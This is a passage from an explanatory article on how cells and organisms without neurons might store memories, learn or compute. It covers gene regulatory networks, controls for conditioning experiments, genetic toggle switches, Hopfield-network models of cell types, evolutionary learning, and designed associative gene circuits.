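# Learning, memory and computation in living systems without neurons

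## What would count as memory, learning or computation without neurons?

Most research on learning has studied animals with nervous systems, and biologists usually explain how these animals learn in terms of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Bacteria, yeasts, fungi, slime moulds and the cells of an animal's liver or skin have no synapses. Researchers have nevertheless reported that some of these systems respond differently after experience, that a few link one stimulus with another, and that some perform computations. Biologists have argued about such reports since the early twentieth century. They disagree about the facts, but much of the dispute is about what words such as "learning" mean. Where one biologist reports learning, another may attribute the same behaviour to exhaustion of the cell or to food left in the dish.

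### How genes regulate one another

Many of the claims concern genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes hold the information for making a protein, the kind of molecule that does most of a cell's work. MedlinePlus' *How Genes Work*, a primer from the US National Library of Medicine, describes the two steps from gene to protein. In transcription, the cell copies the gene's sequence into a related molecule, messenger RNA. In translation, a molecular complex called the ribosome moves along that copy three letters at a time and joins amino acids into a protein. Biologists call the whole process gene expression.

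A cell expresses only a fraction of its genes at any moment, which is why a brain cell and a liver cell with the same DNA look and behave differently. Cells control gene expression mostly by regulating transcription. Signals from the environment or from other cells activate transcription factors, proteins that bind to a gene's regulatory DNA and raise or lower its rate of transcription. *Gene Expression*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, compares gene expression to both an on/off switch and a volume control, because it determines both whether a product is made and how much.

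Transcription factors are themselves the products of genes. The protein from gene A can switch on gene B, B's protein can switch off gene C, and C's protein can act on A. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that regulate one another in this way, together with their interactions. Loops in the network matter most for memory because a loop can keep a gene on after the signal that switched it on has gone.

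Modellers describe these networks in two main ways. A Boolean model gives each gene one of two states, ON or OFF, and an update rule made from AND, OR and NOT. Gene C might follow the rule "C is on at the next step if A is on and B is off now". Three genes have 2^3 = 8 possible joint states, and ten genes have 1,024. In the simplest version, all genes update together. Because the number of joint states is finite and the rules are fixed, the network must eventually return to a state it has already visited. From then on, it either stays in that state or repeats a cycle of states. That state or cycle is an attractor if the network also returns to it after a small disturbance.

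The other way uses differential equations, which follow concentrations through time. Let x be the concentration of a protein and s the strength of the signal that switches on its gene:

dx/dt = β·s^n/(K^n + s^n) − γ·x

The first term is production. Its S-shaped part, the Hill function, is near zero for a weak signal, reaches one half when s equals K, and levels off near one for a strong signal. The parameter n sets how steep the rise is, and β is the maximum production rate. The second term is loss, which occurs because proteins break down and growth dilutes them. With a steady signal, x settles where production equals loss. If the signal stops, x falls as e^(−γt). With γ at 0.1 per hour, half the protein remains after about seven hours, so the cell still carries a trace of the signal. A quantity that rises with each stimulus and decays between stimuli is called a leaky integrator.

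*CLL to Richter syndrome*, a 2025 study that modelled a leukaemia with a Boolean network, notes that differential equations give fairly precise times and concentrations but need a lot of good data to fix their parameters. It adds that such data are expensive in biology and often missing. Boolean models can be much larger but give only qualitative predictions. According to *Computational Models for Clinical Applications in Personalized Medicine*, a 2022 set of guidelines, equation models usually cover a single pathway or a few reactions. *Time-Delayed Models of Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that mathematicians have rigorously derived some Boolean models as coarse-grained versions of differential-equation models. But if a simulated network "learns" only at particular parameter values, and nobody has measured those values in a cell, the result is weak evidence that the cell can learn.

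### Memory and the simplest kinds of learning

In this literature, "memory" is a broad term for any lasting effect of a past event on how a system responds later. A creased sheet of paper counts, because it folds more easily along the same line the second time. The leftover protein described above also counts.

Psychologists use "associative memory" to mean a learned link between two stimuli, such as a bell and food. People who work on network models often use it to mean the recall of a whole stored pattern from part of it, as when a few notes bring back an entire song. In a gene network, the stored pattern would be an attractor, and the network would drift into it from similar states. A network can do this with fixed wiring and without ever having received two stimuli together, so pattern recall is not evidence of a learned link.

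Learning is narrower than memory. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) start from a broad definition of learning as a persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that depends on experience. They point out that this is too broad, because it includes maturation and shifts in motivation. An animal that ignored food this morning and eats it tonight may simply have become hungry. In *Learning Outside the Brain*, Gunawardena (2022) would also count gains in information about the environment that can influence later behaviour, even without a visible response. The common minimum is a change in response caused by experience, but researchers disagree about what more learning should require.

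Habituation is the most basic kind. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway wakes at every train for a few nights and then sleeps through them; after a month away, the trains wake them again. Both halves of the story matter. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, set out the ten traditional hallmarks of habituation and treat only two as necessary: the response declines with repetition, and it recovers when the stimulus stops. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026) gives a compact formula for the decline:

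R_n = R_∞ + (R_1 − R_∞)·e^(−(n−1)/n_a)

Here R_n is the response to the n-th presentation, R_∞ is the floor, and n_a sets how many repetitions the drop takes. With a first response of 10, a floor of 2 and n_a = 3, the fourth response is about 4.9. The formula has no term for recovery, so the responses of a slowly dying cell could fit it just as well.

Habituation also differs from adaptation, in which the response to a constant stimulus settles back to a set level. Smart and colleagues give mathematical examples of systems that show either without the other. They also describe a habituating electronic circuit made with a resistor, a capacitor and diodes, which suggests that habituation alone is weak evidence of intelligence in a cell.

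In sensitization, the response grows after repeated or strong stimulation. For example, a person alone in a house who has just heard a loud bang jumps at every creak. The person has become jumpier in general and has not learned to link creaks with bangs, since the two never occurred together.

Pavlovian conditioning requires a relation between stimuli. A cat comes running at the sound of a tin opener because that sound has regularly come before food. The food is the unconditioned stimulus because it had its effect from the start, and the sound is the conditioned stimulus because it gained its effect through the pairing. Neutral stimuli are hard to find for single cells, since almost anything a researcher can do to a cell may already provoke some response. For organisms that do not respond to neutral stimuli, Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and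 learning*, a primer for bioengineers, suggest pairing a weakly effective stimulus with a strong one and testing whether the weak one comes to produce the strong response. They accept this as associative learning if the controls are in place.

### What the controls are for

Suppose a researcher gives a cell a flash of light followed by a dose of an irritant, twenty times, and afterwards the light alone makes the cell contract. The pairing might explain this, but so might the twenty flashes alone, or the twenty doses alone, which could have left the cell ready to contract at any stimulus. *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* (Rescorla, 1967) set the standard psychologists still use to judge control groups. A good control keeps as much of the experiment as possible and removes only the dependence of one stimulus on the other. For the light and the irritant, the usual control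 groups work as follows.

| Group | What it receives | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned stimulus alone | Light only | Repeated light changes the response to light | Any effect of the irritant |
| Unconditioned stimulus alone | Irritant only | The irritant sensitizes the cell to everything | At the test, light is new to this group and familiar to the trained one |
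| Blank | Neither | The cell contracts spontaneously, or changes with time | Any effect of either stimulus |
| Explicitly unpaired | Both, always far apart | Exposure to both stimuli is enough without pairing | Light may come to signal a period free of irritant |
| Truly random | Both, on independent random schedules | The same, without that signal | Chance pairings may teach something |

In the first row, *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* defines associative change as a difference between the response to stimulus a after a has been paired with b and the response to a after a has been presented alone. This is the conditioned-stimulus-alone control, and it is a weak test because a system that b had merely sensitized would pass it.

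Psychologists disagree about the last two rows. Rescorla objected that explicit unpairing replaces one relation with another, so the control animals can learn "no shock now". He proposed running the two stimuli from independent random timers instead. In *Probability of shock in the presence and absence of CS*, he then tested the idea with a tone and a shock. Animals showed no conditioning to the tone when the shock was equally likely with and without it, but substantial conditioning when the same probability of shock applied only during the tone. A teaching text at Tufts University favors the explicitly unpaired group, citing later evidence that random schedules can themselves produce associative learning.

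Abramson and Levin also recommend explicit unpairing. They suggest presenting the conditioned stimulus (A) and the unconditioned stimulus (B) singly, in the order ABBA BAAB, at half the interval used for the paired group. If paired trials come every ten minutes, single stimuli come every five, which keeps presentations of A roughly ten minutes apart on average. The choice of control may matter less than the dispute suggests for deciding whether a cell can learn a relation between stimuli, because a cell that has learned "light means no irritant" has learned a relation. But the choice does matter for the size of the effect, because an explicitly unpaired group can fall below its own baseline and make the trained group seem to have learned more than it did.

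Fatigue and damage need separate tests. If a cell stops contracting when a researcher taps it, recovery after a rest is evidence against permanent injury, but an exhausted contractile apparatus would also recover. To test for exhaustion, the researcher can try a different stimulus, such as an electric pulse. If the cell still contracts fully, the apparatus works and the change is specific to the tap. In conditioning experiments, Abramson and Levin advise long gaps between trials to prevent fatigue. They use the group that receives only the unconditioned stimulus to check that the original response stays strong.

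Another important possibility with small organisms in a dish is that the trace of past experience may lie in the water rather than in the organism. In the early 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a culture of *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer that eats bacteria, and found that more of the cells then clung to a clean wire. As Gershman and colleagues recount, her first comparison group had no training, so she added a group that met only the bare wire, and its behavior did not change. Critics replied that leftover bacteria near the wire could be attracting the trained cells. The bare-wire group does not address this objection, because its wire brought in no bacteria, but moving the trained cells to fresh medium before the test would.

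### When a physical process computes

To call a process a computation, a researcher must specify its inputs and outputs and show that the mapping between them is reliable. For example, a gene might make a fluorescent protein only when two sugars are both present. The sugars are the inputs, the fluorescence is the output, and the mapping is AND. To support the claim, the researcher must test all four combinations (neither sugar, each alone, both) and decide in advance how bright a cell must be to count as ON. Without that second step the claim means almost nothing, because someone who can choose afterwards which physical states count as which values can interpret almost any object as computing almost any function.

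Reliability matters more as circuits grow. If each gate is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten gates in a chain will be correct only about 60% of the time.

Computation can also be analog, meaning that it uses continuous quantities such as concentrations. In the equation above, with n = 1 and a signal far below K, the protein settles at a level close to (β/γK)·s, so the gene multiplies its input by a constant. Neither digital nor analog computation requires memory. An AND gate whose output depends only on the sugars present now keeps no record of earlier ones, so showing that cells compute does not show that they learn.

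### Three kinds of evidence

A computer simulation shows what follows from a set of equations. It can establish that a network with certain interactions can hold a memory or respond to pairing. Controls are easy to run because the researcher can restart every group from an identical state, and fatigue and damage occur only if the model includes them. The simulation does not show whether any cell has those interactions at those strengths.

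To engineer a cell, researchers insert genes they have designed and test whether the cell behaves as intended. Success shows that real molecules can produce the behaviour despite random fluctuations and dilution as the cell grows. It does not show whether evolution ever produced such a circuit.

Only experiments on unmodified organisms can show that living things learn or compute without an engineer's help. These experiments are also the hardest to control, and they often leave the mechanism unknown. Failures are hard to interpret too. Abramson and Levin cite stingless bees that showed no conditioning when researchers restrained them in tubes, but learned rapidly in small bottles where they could touch the stimuli through a screen. An amoeba might also fail because of its container, so a failed experiment is weak evidence that it cannot learn. Theory can also be well ahead of experiment.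 In a 2022 survey of the field, Gunawardena cited several theoretical studies suggesting that single cells have the computational capacity for complex learning, but judged that nobody had yet done the definitive experiments on single-celled organisms.

### Three timescales of change

A culture of cells can respond differently today from yesterday for three quite different reasons.

Individual cells may have changed within their own lives, as when a cell habituates to a tap and recovers an hour later.

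Cells may also have passed a change on to their descendants without altering the DNA sequence. The simplest way is to pass on leftover protein. If the cells make no more of it, its concentration halves at each division and is down to about 3% after five. Epigenetic marks, which are chemical modifications that affect whether a gene is on or off, can last longer. MedlinePlus gives DNA methylation as a common example, in which small chemical groups attach to DNA and silence a gene. Gershman and colleagues explain that such marks can survive DNA copying because enzymes restore the pattern on the new strand.

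The remaining possibility is natural selection. In a culture of a million bacteria, 1% might tolerate a toxin. The toxin kills the rest, and the 10,000 survivors divide about seven times, bringing the culture back to a million cells that nearly all tolerate it. The culture as a whole has changed its response after experience, although no individual cell has. Researchers can distinguish selection from learning by individual cells by following single cells under a microscope or by counting the dead.

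Some cases span more than one timescale. Many bacteria carry CRISPR, an immune system that cuts a piece of DNA from an invading virus and stores it in the bacterium's own genome, where it later serves as a guide for destroying the same virus. Gunawardena counts this as learning by an individual cell, and since the record is in DNA, the cell's descendants inherit it. He contrasts it with immune learning in mammals, which works by selection among populations of cells, so the body may be said to learn even if its individual cells do not. Gelber's *Paramecium* may be another case that spans timescales. She reported that the trained response lasted three hours, which is long enough for a *Paramecium* to reproduce twice, so the cells she tested may have been the granddaughters of the cells she trained.

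## How can a network of genes store a memory?

If a cell stops making a protein when the signal that triggered it ends, the protein disappears within hours or a few cell divisions. To remember the signal for longer, the cell has to keep making the protein. The simplest way is for the protein to be a transcription factor that activates its own gene, so that the protein already present causes more to be made.

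### One gene that switches itself on

Let x be the concentration of such a protein and s the rate of production that an outside signal drives:

dx/dt = s + x²/(1 + x²) − 0.45x

The middle term is the production that the protein itself drives, a Hill function with n = 2 and K = 1, and the last term is loss. With a weak signal, s = 0.02, production equals loss at concentrations of about 0.05, 0.53 and 1.69. The lowest and highest are stable, and 0.53 is a tipping point. At x = 0.4, production is 0.158 and loss is 0.18, so the concentration falls. At x = 0.6, production is 0.285 and loss is 0.27, so it rises. A system with two stable states under the same conditions is bistable.

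Suppose the gene is off and the signal jumps to s = 0.2. At that strength the only steady state is near 2.3, so x starts to climb, and it crosses the tipping point after about 3 time units. If the pulse lasts 1 time unit, x reaches only about 0.21, which is below the tipping point, so it falls back to 0.05 when s returns to 0.02. If the pulse lasts 5 time units, x reaches about 0.95, and after the pulse it keeps rising to 1.69 and stays there. The gene now stores one bit of information about its past, namely whether there has been a long pulse.

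The gene's state depends on past signals as well as the present one, a property called hysteresis. If s rises slowly from zero, the off state disappears at about 0.054 and the gene turns on. It stays on when s falls below 0.054 again, and even with no signal, the protein maintains itself at about 1.6.

The memory depends on the S-shaped response. With n = 1, the production curve only bends downwards, so it crosses the straight line of loss once, giving a single stable state. The memory also depends on loss being slow enough. If the 0.45 in the equation becomes 0.55, the on state disappears. Since growth dilutes proteins, a cell that starts to grow faster could lose the memory without any signal to erase it.

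### Two genes that switch each other off

Two genes can do the same job by repressing each other. Let u and v be the concentrations of two repressors, each of which blocks production of the other:

du/dt = 10/(1 + v²) − u

dv/dt = 10/(1 + u²) − v

One stable state has u near 9.9 and v near 0.1, and the other has these values swapped. The system also balances at u = v = 2, but even the smallest excess of either repressor grows until that repressor has shut off the other.

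Gardner, Cantor and Collins built this circuit in living bacteria and described it in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli* (2000). They put both repressor genes on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. One gene made the Lac repressor, which the chemical IPTG disables. In most versions the other gene made a repressor that falls apart at 42 °C. A gene for a green fluorescent protein was next to the heat-sensitive repressor's gene, so cells glowed in only one of the two states.

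Gardner and colleagues grew cells carrying six variants of the switch with IPTG for six hours, then without it for five. Five variants kept glowing without IPTG, while control cells that lacked the mutual repression went dark. Seven hours of heat, or of a second chemical in the variants with a different repressor, then turned the five variants off, and they stayed off for the remaining 5.5 hours. The sixth variant could not keep glowing without IPTG. Its second repressor was weaker, which probably left the two sides of the switch unbalanced.

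In a longer test, they split one culture in two and gave IPTG to half of it for six hours. Both halves then grew without IPTG for 22 hours, with repeated transfers to fresh medium, and each stayed in its own state. The halves had the same genes and medium, so only their histories differed. Leftover protein alone could not have lasted through 22 hours of growth. In the toggle switch, the repressor that a daughter cell inherits keeps the opposing gene off, so the daughter continues to make that repressor.

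Growth affected how quickly the cells could change state. Switching off took 35 minutes or less, because heat destroys the repressor it targets almost at once. Switching on began after three to four hours and took up to six, because IPTG disables the Lac repressor without removing it, and the cells had to dilute the old molecules by growing.

### What noise does to a switch

The equations predict that identical cells will all flip at exactly the same dose. When Gardner and colleagues grew their cells in 13 concentrations of IPTG, they found a sharp jump at around 40 micromolar, but close to the threshold the culture split into bright and dim cells. The cells had the same genes and medium, but they differed by chance because each cell makes proteins in small random batches.

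Chance matters most when there are few molecules. If a cell has ten copies of a repressor and each is equally likely to go to either daughter cell, one daughter gets two copies or fewer in about one division in nine. With a thousand copies, a split that uneven almost never happens.

Hasan, Kurata and Pechmann (2019), in *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network*, simulated a related circuit with and without such fluctuations. A temporary signal pushed the network into a new state, and they counted a memory as successful if the proteins stayed near their new levels long after the signal ended. This required a Hill exponent of at least 4 without fluctuations and 8 with them. Adding negative autoregulation, in which each protein slows its own production and so damps its fluctuations, reduced the exponent needed with fluctuations to 7.

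These responses are very steep, but not every circuit needs responses this steep. Gardner and colleagues used exponents of 2.5 and 1 to draw the curves for their toggle switch, which held its state for 22 hours in real cells. The exponent a circuit needs depends on its other parameters, including how many molecules it uses. The simulations do show that a circuit can be bistable in theory and still lose its memory in a noisy cell.

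### Storing whole patterns

A toggle switch has two states, but an animal has hundreds of cell types, each with its own pattern of active genes. To study how one network could hold many patterns, modellers have borrowed an idea from the physicist John Hopfield, who in 1982 described a simplified network of neurons with associative memory, meaning that it recalls stored patterns. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews the mathematics and its biological uses.

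Each unit i has a state x_i of +1 or −1, which for a gene means on or off. At each step, one randomly chosen unit adds up the influences of all the others and takes the sign of the total:

x_i ← sign(Σ_j J_ij·x_j)

J_ij is the weight of the link from unit j to unit i, and a unit has no link to itself. To store P patterns in N units, Hopfield set the weights directly from the patterns:

J_ij = (1/N)·Σ_μ ξ_μi·ξ_μj

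Here ξ_μi is the state of unit i in pattern μ. Two genes that are in the same state in most patterns get a positive weight and activate each other, while genes that are mostly in opposite states repress each other.

This example has eight genes and two patterns, A and B. The table shows what happens when gene 1 of pattern A is in the wrong state.

| Gene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
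| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern A with gene 1 flipped | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Weight of link to gene 1 | | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Influence on gene 1 | | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Genes 1 and 2 have the same state in both patterns, so the weight between them is (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25. Genes 1 and 3 have the same state in A but opposite states in B, so their weight is zero. Each gene's influence on gene 1 is its current state times the weight between them, and these influences add up to +0.75. Because the sum is positive, a single update turns gene 1 back on and restores pattern A. Updating any of the other seven genes first changes nothing, because each is already in the state that its inputs would produce.

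Hopfield also defined a quantity he called energy:

E = −½·Σ_ij x_i·J_ij·x_j

In the example, E is −1.5 with gene 1 flipped and −3 after the repair. As long as the weights are symmetric (J_ij = J_ji), every update that changes a unit lowers E. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing, and the state it stops in is an attractor. The energy E measures how badly the units conflict with their links, and is unrelated to the energy a cell gets from fuel.

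The toggle switch is a two-gene Hopfield network. Storing the pattern +− gives a weight of −½ between the genes, which is mutual repression, and the network also settles into −+. Hopfield networks always store such mirror images, with every sign flipped. If genes 1 and 2 of pattern A are both flipped, the result is equally close to A and to the mirror image of B, and where the network settles depends on the order of the updates. Unintended attractors are called spurious, and they include both mirror images and blends in which each unit has the majority value from three patterns.

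There is a limit to how many patterns fit. When the network is in one stored pattern, that pattern contributes a signal of size 1 to each unit, and the others contribute random interference of typical size √(P/N). For random patterns, recall breaks down at about 0.14 patterns per unit, or 140 patterns in a thousand genes. At that ratio the interference is about 0.37, so only around 0.4% of the units would flip wrongly at the first update, but each wrong unit then adds to the interference on the rest. (The example above has 0.25 patterns per gene and works because A and B agree on exactly half of their genes, so that neither disturbs the other.)

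### Cell types as attractors

In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Each valley floor represents a mature cell type, and a ball pushed a little way up the side rolls back down. In a Hopfield model, the valleys are low-energy regions around stored patterns of gene expression.

The comparison became more appealing in 2006, when Takahashi and Yamanaka turned connective-tissue cells from mice into cells resembling embryonic stem cells by forcing them to make just four transcription factors. More than a thousand other genes for regulatory proteins then had to adopt the activity levels of the new cell type, which looks a lot like recalling a whole pattern from a small part.

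Lang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Epigenetic landscapes explain partially reprogrammed cells and identify key reprogramming genes*, built a model of this kind from real data. They collected 601 measurements of gene expression in mouse cells, covering 63 cell types and 1,337 regulatory genes, and marked each gene as high or low in each type. These 63 patterns were the only biological data used to set the weights, so the model did not require measurements of which genes act on which others.

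The weights guarantee that the 63 cell types are stable, so their stability is not a finding. Lang and colleagues did test how far a pattern could be disturbed and still recover. They flipped 15% of the genes in the stem-cell pattern, and another 2% at intervals to imitate errors at cell division, and the simulated cell still returned to the stem-cell state. It also returned after they deleted a random 20% of the links.

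Their more interesting predictions concerned things they had not built into the model. Reprogramming experiments often produce odd, stable cells that match no natural type. Lang and colleagues proposed that these are spurious attractors, and therefore blends of a few natural types, which need not include the experiment's starting or target type. They reanalysed published data on such cells and reported qualitative agreement. However, their threshold for counting a natural type as part of a blend was two standard deviations, which a random pattern would pass for about three of the 63 types. How strongly the odd cells resemble each component is therefore better evidence than the number of components.

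Lang and colleagues also used the model to score each gene on how useful it should be in reprogramming. All four of Yamanaka's factors ranked in the top 50 for stem cells, which happened once in a million trials with shuffled gene labels. But any method that picks out genes typical of stem cells would beat shuffled labels. The model failed a harder test, which was to simulate the reprogramming itself. Yamanaka's four factors converted simulated cells at about the same rate as a randomly chosen protocol.

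Others have used the same picture for disease and development. *The Problem of Colliding Networks and its Relation to Cancer* (2012) simulated the fusion of two cells in a network that stored 90 cell types, and the hybrid ended up in one of many spurious states. *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks* (2026) describes recent models in which immature cells that can still become several types correspond to mixtures of stored patterns. These models use a later kind of Hopfield network, which has a sharper update rule and a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of units.

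### Where the analogy strains

Real cell types are far from random patterns. B cells and T cells, two kinds of immune cell, have a 77% overlap in the data of Lang and colleagues. The model stores 63 patterns in 1,337 genes, a ratio of about 0.05, which is well under the limit of 0.14, but that limit assumes the patterns are unrelated. The plain rule works poorly with similar patterns, because a cell close to one pattern is also close to its relatives, and they all pull on it. Lang and colleagues used a correction called the projection method, which uses the inverse of the table of correlations between patterns to discount what they have in common. With this correction, a B cell has no T-cell component. However, the correction makes each weight depend on every stored pattern at once, and it is not obvious how a cell would arrive at such weights.

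It is also hard to believe that 1,337 genes all act on one another, which would take about 893,000 two-way links. *Master regulators as order parameters of gene expression states* (2020) suggests how the model could work without so many direct links. If each cell type has master regulators that switch on that type's genes, and those genes in turn support the regulators, then the rest of the genes behave as though Hopfield links joined them. The links would summarize what the master regulators do. This makes the model more plausible, but a fitted weight may not correspond to any molecule binding to any gene.

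Symmetry is a bigger problem, because gene A's product may act on gene B without any effect in return, or with the opposite effect. Suppose A activates B, B represses A, and both start on. B turns A off, and without A, B goes off too. With B gone, A comes back on and turns B on again, and the cycle repeats forever. Symmetric weights would make this cycle impossible, because the energy would fall at every step and so could not return to its starting value.

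Some modellers use this asymmetry. In *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development*, Paczkó, Vörös and colleagues (2024) modelled the formation of human blood cells through 13 stages. Their network has weights that hold each stage steady for a while and weights that push it from one stage to the next. Outside signals determine which path it takes at a fork. With signals at the right times, the simulated cell passed through the stages in sequence and became a precursor of either immune cells or red blood cells. The researchers had built the order of the stages into the weights, so the simulation shows that one fixed network can hold such a programme, but not whether blood cells use one like it.

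Piñero, Ginne and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal Hopfield nets for angiogenesis*, tested whether asymmetry improves the fit to data. They studied 1,896 human cells of the kind that line blood vessels, taken from a laboratory device in which new vessels were sprouting. These cells come in three forms, and the model stored each form as a pattern of expression across 1,873 genes. The researchers used RNA velocity, a sequencing method, to estimate which way each cell's gene expression was heading. They fitted symmetric and asymmetric versions of the model to 1,516 of the cells, and the asymmetric version better predicted the changes in gene expression in the remaining 380.

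The fitted network could also cycle among the three forms without settling, but this result is less certain because it depended on how many hours ahead the cells' changes were extrapolated when fitting the model. The network settled when the extrapolation was shorter than about four hours and cycled when it was longer. At the chosen value of five hours, one cycle takes 268 hours, but the cells had spent only five days in the device before sequencing, so nobody has watched a cell complete a cycle. Even for the 380 test cells, the model could only be compared with extrapolated changes, because sequencing destroys a cell before its later state can be measured.

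### Where the stored patterns come from

In a Hopfield model of the brain, the weights are supposed to come from experience. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together, and the formula for J_ij is a simple version of that rule. In the models of cell types, the modeller computes the weights from expression data and then keeps them fixed, so a simulated liver cell recalls the liver pattern without having learned it. If anything in nature set the weights, evolution is the obvious candidate.

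In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that evolving systems can learn in a literal sense. Learning theory explains how a system can improve in small steps and use information from past experience to guide its later behaviour. They think evolving systems can do the same, and that this might help to explain how organisms become good at evolving.

Suppose the environment favours a pattern of gene states ξ, and gene j is already in its favoured state. A mutation that adds a small amount d to the link from gene j to gene i changes the total influence on gene i by d·ξ_j. The mutation helps if it pushes gene i towards its own favoured state ξ_i, which happens when d has the same sign as ξ_i·ξ_j. So selection tends to keep mutations that make genes activate each other when the environment favours them in the same state, and repress each other when it favours them in opposite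 states. Hebb's rule changes the weights in the same direction. The mutations are random, and no gene has to detect another gene's state.

In the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), one of the researchers uses limb length as an example. An animal whose limbs vary in length together can become taller through one change, whereas an animal whose limbs vary independently needs several, and the lopsided stages in between may be worse off. *Evolutionary Connectionism* cites an analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues in which such correlations evolve by themselves. Traits that selection favours together come to vary together, and traits that it pushes in opposite directions come to vary oppositely.

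A population that has evolved in several environments could carry several patterns in one network. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier simulation by Watson and others in which this happened. The evolved networks could produce body forms that had been successful in past environments, either spontaneously or when a new environment partly resembled an old one.

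In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) compared the weights that evolved in a simulated gene network with weights they calculated by hand using a modified Hebbian rule. They simulated a population of 100 individuals, each with a network of 100 genes whose link weights all started at zero. Three environments alternated at random. In each one, the network had to develop from a particular embryonic pattern into a particular adult pattern, and individuals that came closer to the target replaced others. An environment lasted until the population had mastered it, or for 10,000 generations. Averaged over 300 runs, the evolved weights had the signs the rule predicted, except that most genes had also evolved to repress themselves.

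Their rule differs from Hopfield's because a gene that is off makes no product and so cannot influence other genes, whereas an inactive unit in Hopfield's version counts as −1 and still influences the others. If a gene is off in all the embryonic and adult patterns, selection cannot act on its outgoing links, and in the simulations these links drifted at random.

The networks also had lower capacity. Each extra gene let networks with hand-built weights store another 0.024 to 0.059 developmental pathways, depending on how many genes were active in each pattern, compared with 0.138 patterns per unit in the classic model. Szilágyi and colleagues warn against comparing the figures too closely, because their networks had to reach the adult pattern from a different embryonic one as well as hold it steady. They did not measure the capacity of evolved networks, which had only three pathways to store.

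Evolved networks can also fail to generalise. Selection rewards whatever works now, so it tends to favour networks that produce the current best form very reliably and nothing else. Kouvaris and colleagues compare this to over-fitting in machine learning, which is like a student memorising the answers to last year's exam and being unable to do this year's. In their simulations, populations evolved with three target forms out of a family of eight. Networks became better at producing the unseen members of the family when the environment was noisy or when selection penalised links, and engineers use similar remedies against over-fitting. Results were poor when the environment changed very quickly or very slowly.

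All of this evidence comes from simulations. There are suggestive cases in nature, and *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* discusses one of the best. In the laboratory, researchers can induce "supersoldiers", an extra-large caste, in several species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally have them. This suggests that the developmental programme has survived unused for 45 to 60 million years. But it might have survived because ordinary soldiers need most of the same genes, and the experiment does not show that selection strengthened the links between those genes in a Hebbian way.

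Even if Watson and Szathmáry are right, the lineage learns, rather than the individual cell. A cell inherits the links between its genes and keeps mostly the same ones for life. Natural selection among its ancestors shaped those links. The same is true of microbes that have evolved to prepare for one condition when they meet another that usually comes before it.

A few theorists have proposed ways for the links to change without selection. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe a model by Owen and colleagues in which chromosome regions with the same chemical marks move close together, and regions close together come to share marks, so the weights depend on the cell's history. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes more generally that in any network whose connections give way slightly under stress, occasional disturbances should produce changes equivalent to associative learning, and that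 gene networks may be such networks. Testing this in a cell would require showing that regulatory links give way under stress and stay changed afterwards. Changing the links may not be the only way to learn within a single lifetime. A stimulus can also push a network with fixed links from one attractor to another, and some modellers have tried to condition gene networks on that basis.

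## Can cells be engineered to learn an association?

A toggle switch can record that a chemical was once present, but Pavlovian conditioning requires a record that two signals came together. Suppose a cell fluoresces in response to a "food" chemical and ignores a "bell" chemical. To learn the link, the cell has to detect that both are present at once and keep a trace of this after they have gone. The trace then has to let the bell chemical trigger fluorescence without the food chemical. In logical terms:

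memory turns on if food AND bell

response = food OR (bell AND memory)

The AND in the top line distinguishes this from sensitization, because food alone cannot set the memory. Without the AND in the bottom line, a trained cell would fluoresce whether or not the bell chemical was there.

### Designs on paper

*Associative learning in biochemical networks* (Ghandi, Ashkenasy and Tannenbaum, 2007) describes an early design without genes or cells. It models a tank with liquid flowing through it and two kinds of self-copying molecule, A and B. Each copies itself when it receives its own growth factor. A and B can also join, and either growth factor makes the joined pair copy itself. In the simulation, the tank received both growth factors until time 100, neither from then until time 130, and only A's after that. B still increased for a while, because A's growth factor made the joined pairs copy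 themselves. When A and B could not join, B washed out.

This probably does not count as associative learning. The model assumes that A and B join and separate so quickly that the number of pairs depends only on how much of each is in the tank. Feeding the growth factors at separate times would therefore give the same result, as long as it left the same amounts of A and B. An explicitly unpaired control could also show the "learned" response.

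Fernando, Liekens and colleagues (2008), in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, designed a gene circuit that does depend on pairing. Let u₁ be the food signal, u₂ the bell signal and p the output protein. Each signal has its own "weight" protein, w₁ or w₂, which determines how strongly that signal can trigger the output:

dp/dt = v_p·[g(u₁)·h(w₁) + g(u₂)·h(w₂)] − δ_p·p

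dw₂/dt = v_w·g(u₂)·p²/(K_p² + p²) − δ_w·w₂

Here g is close to 1 when its signal is present and close to 0 when it is absent, because each signal disables a repressor. The function h is a steep Hill function with an exponent of 4. The cell always makes some w₁, so food always triggers the output protein, but w₂ starts at zero. In a chemical version of Hebb's rule, the cell makes w₂ only when both the bell signal and the output protein are present. Before training, only food can trigger the output protein.

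In the simulation, each signal came in 20-minute pulses. At first, food produced a strong response and the bell produced none. One pulse of both together raised w₂ to about 1,000 nanomolar, and more than eight hours later the bell alone still triggered a full response. The level of the weight protein halves about every two hours, and the learned response disappears after about 10.5 hours, when w₂ has fallen to about 23 nanomolar.

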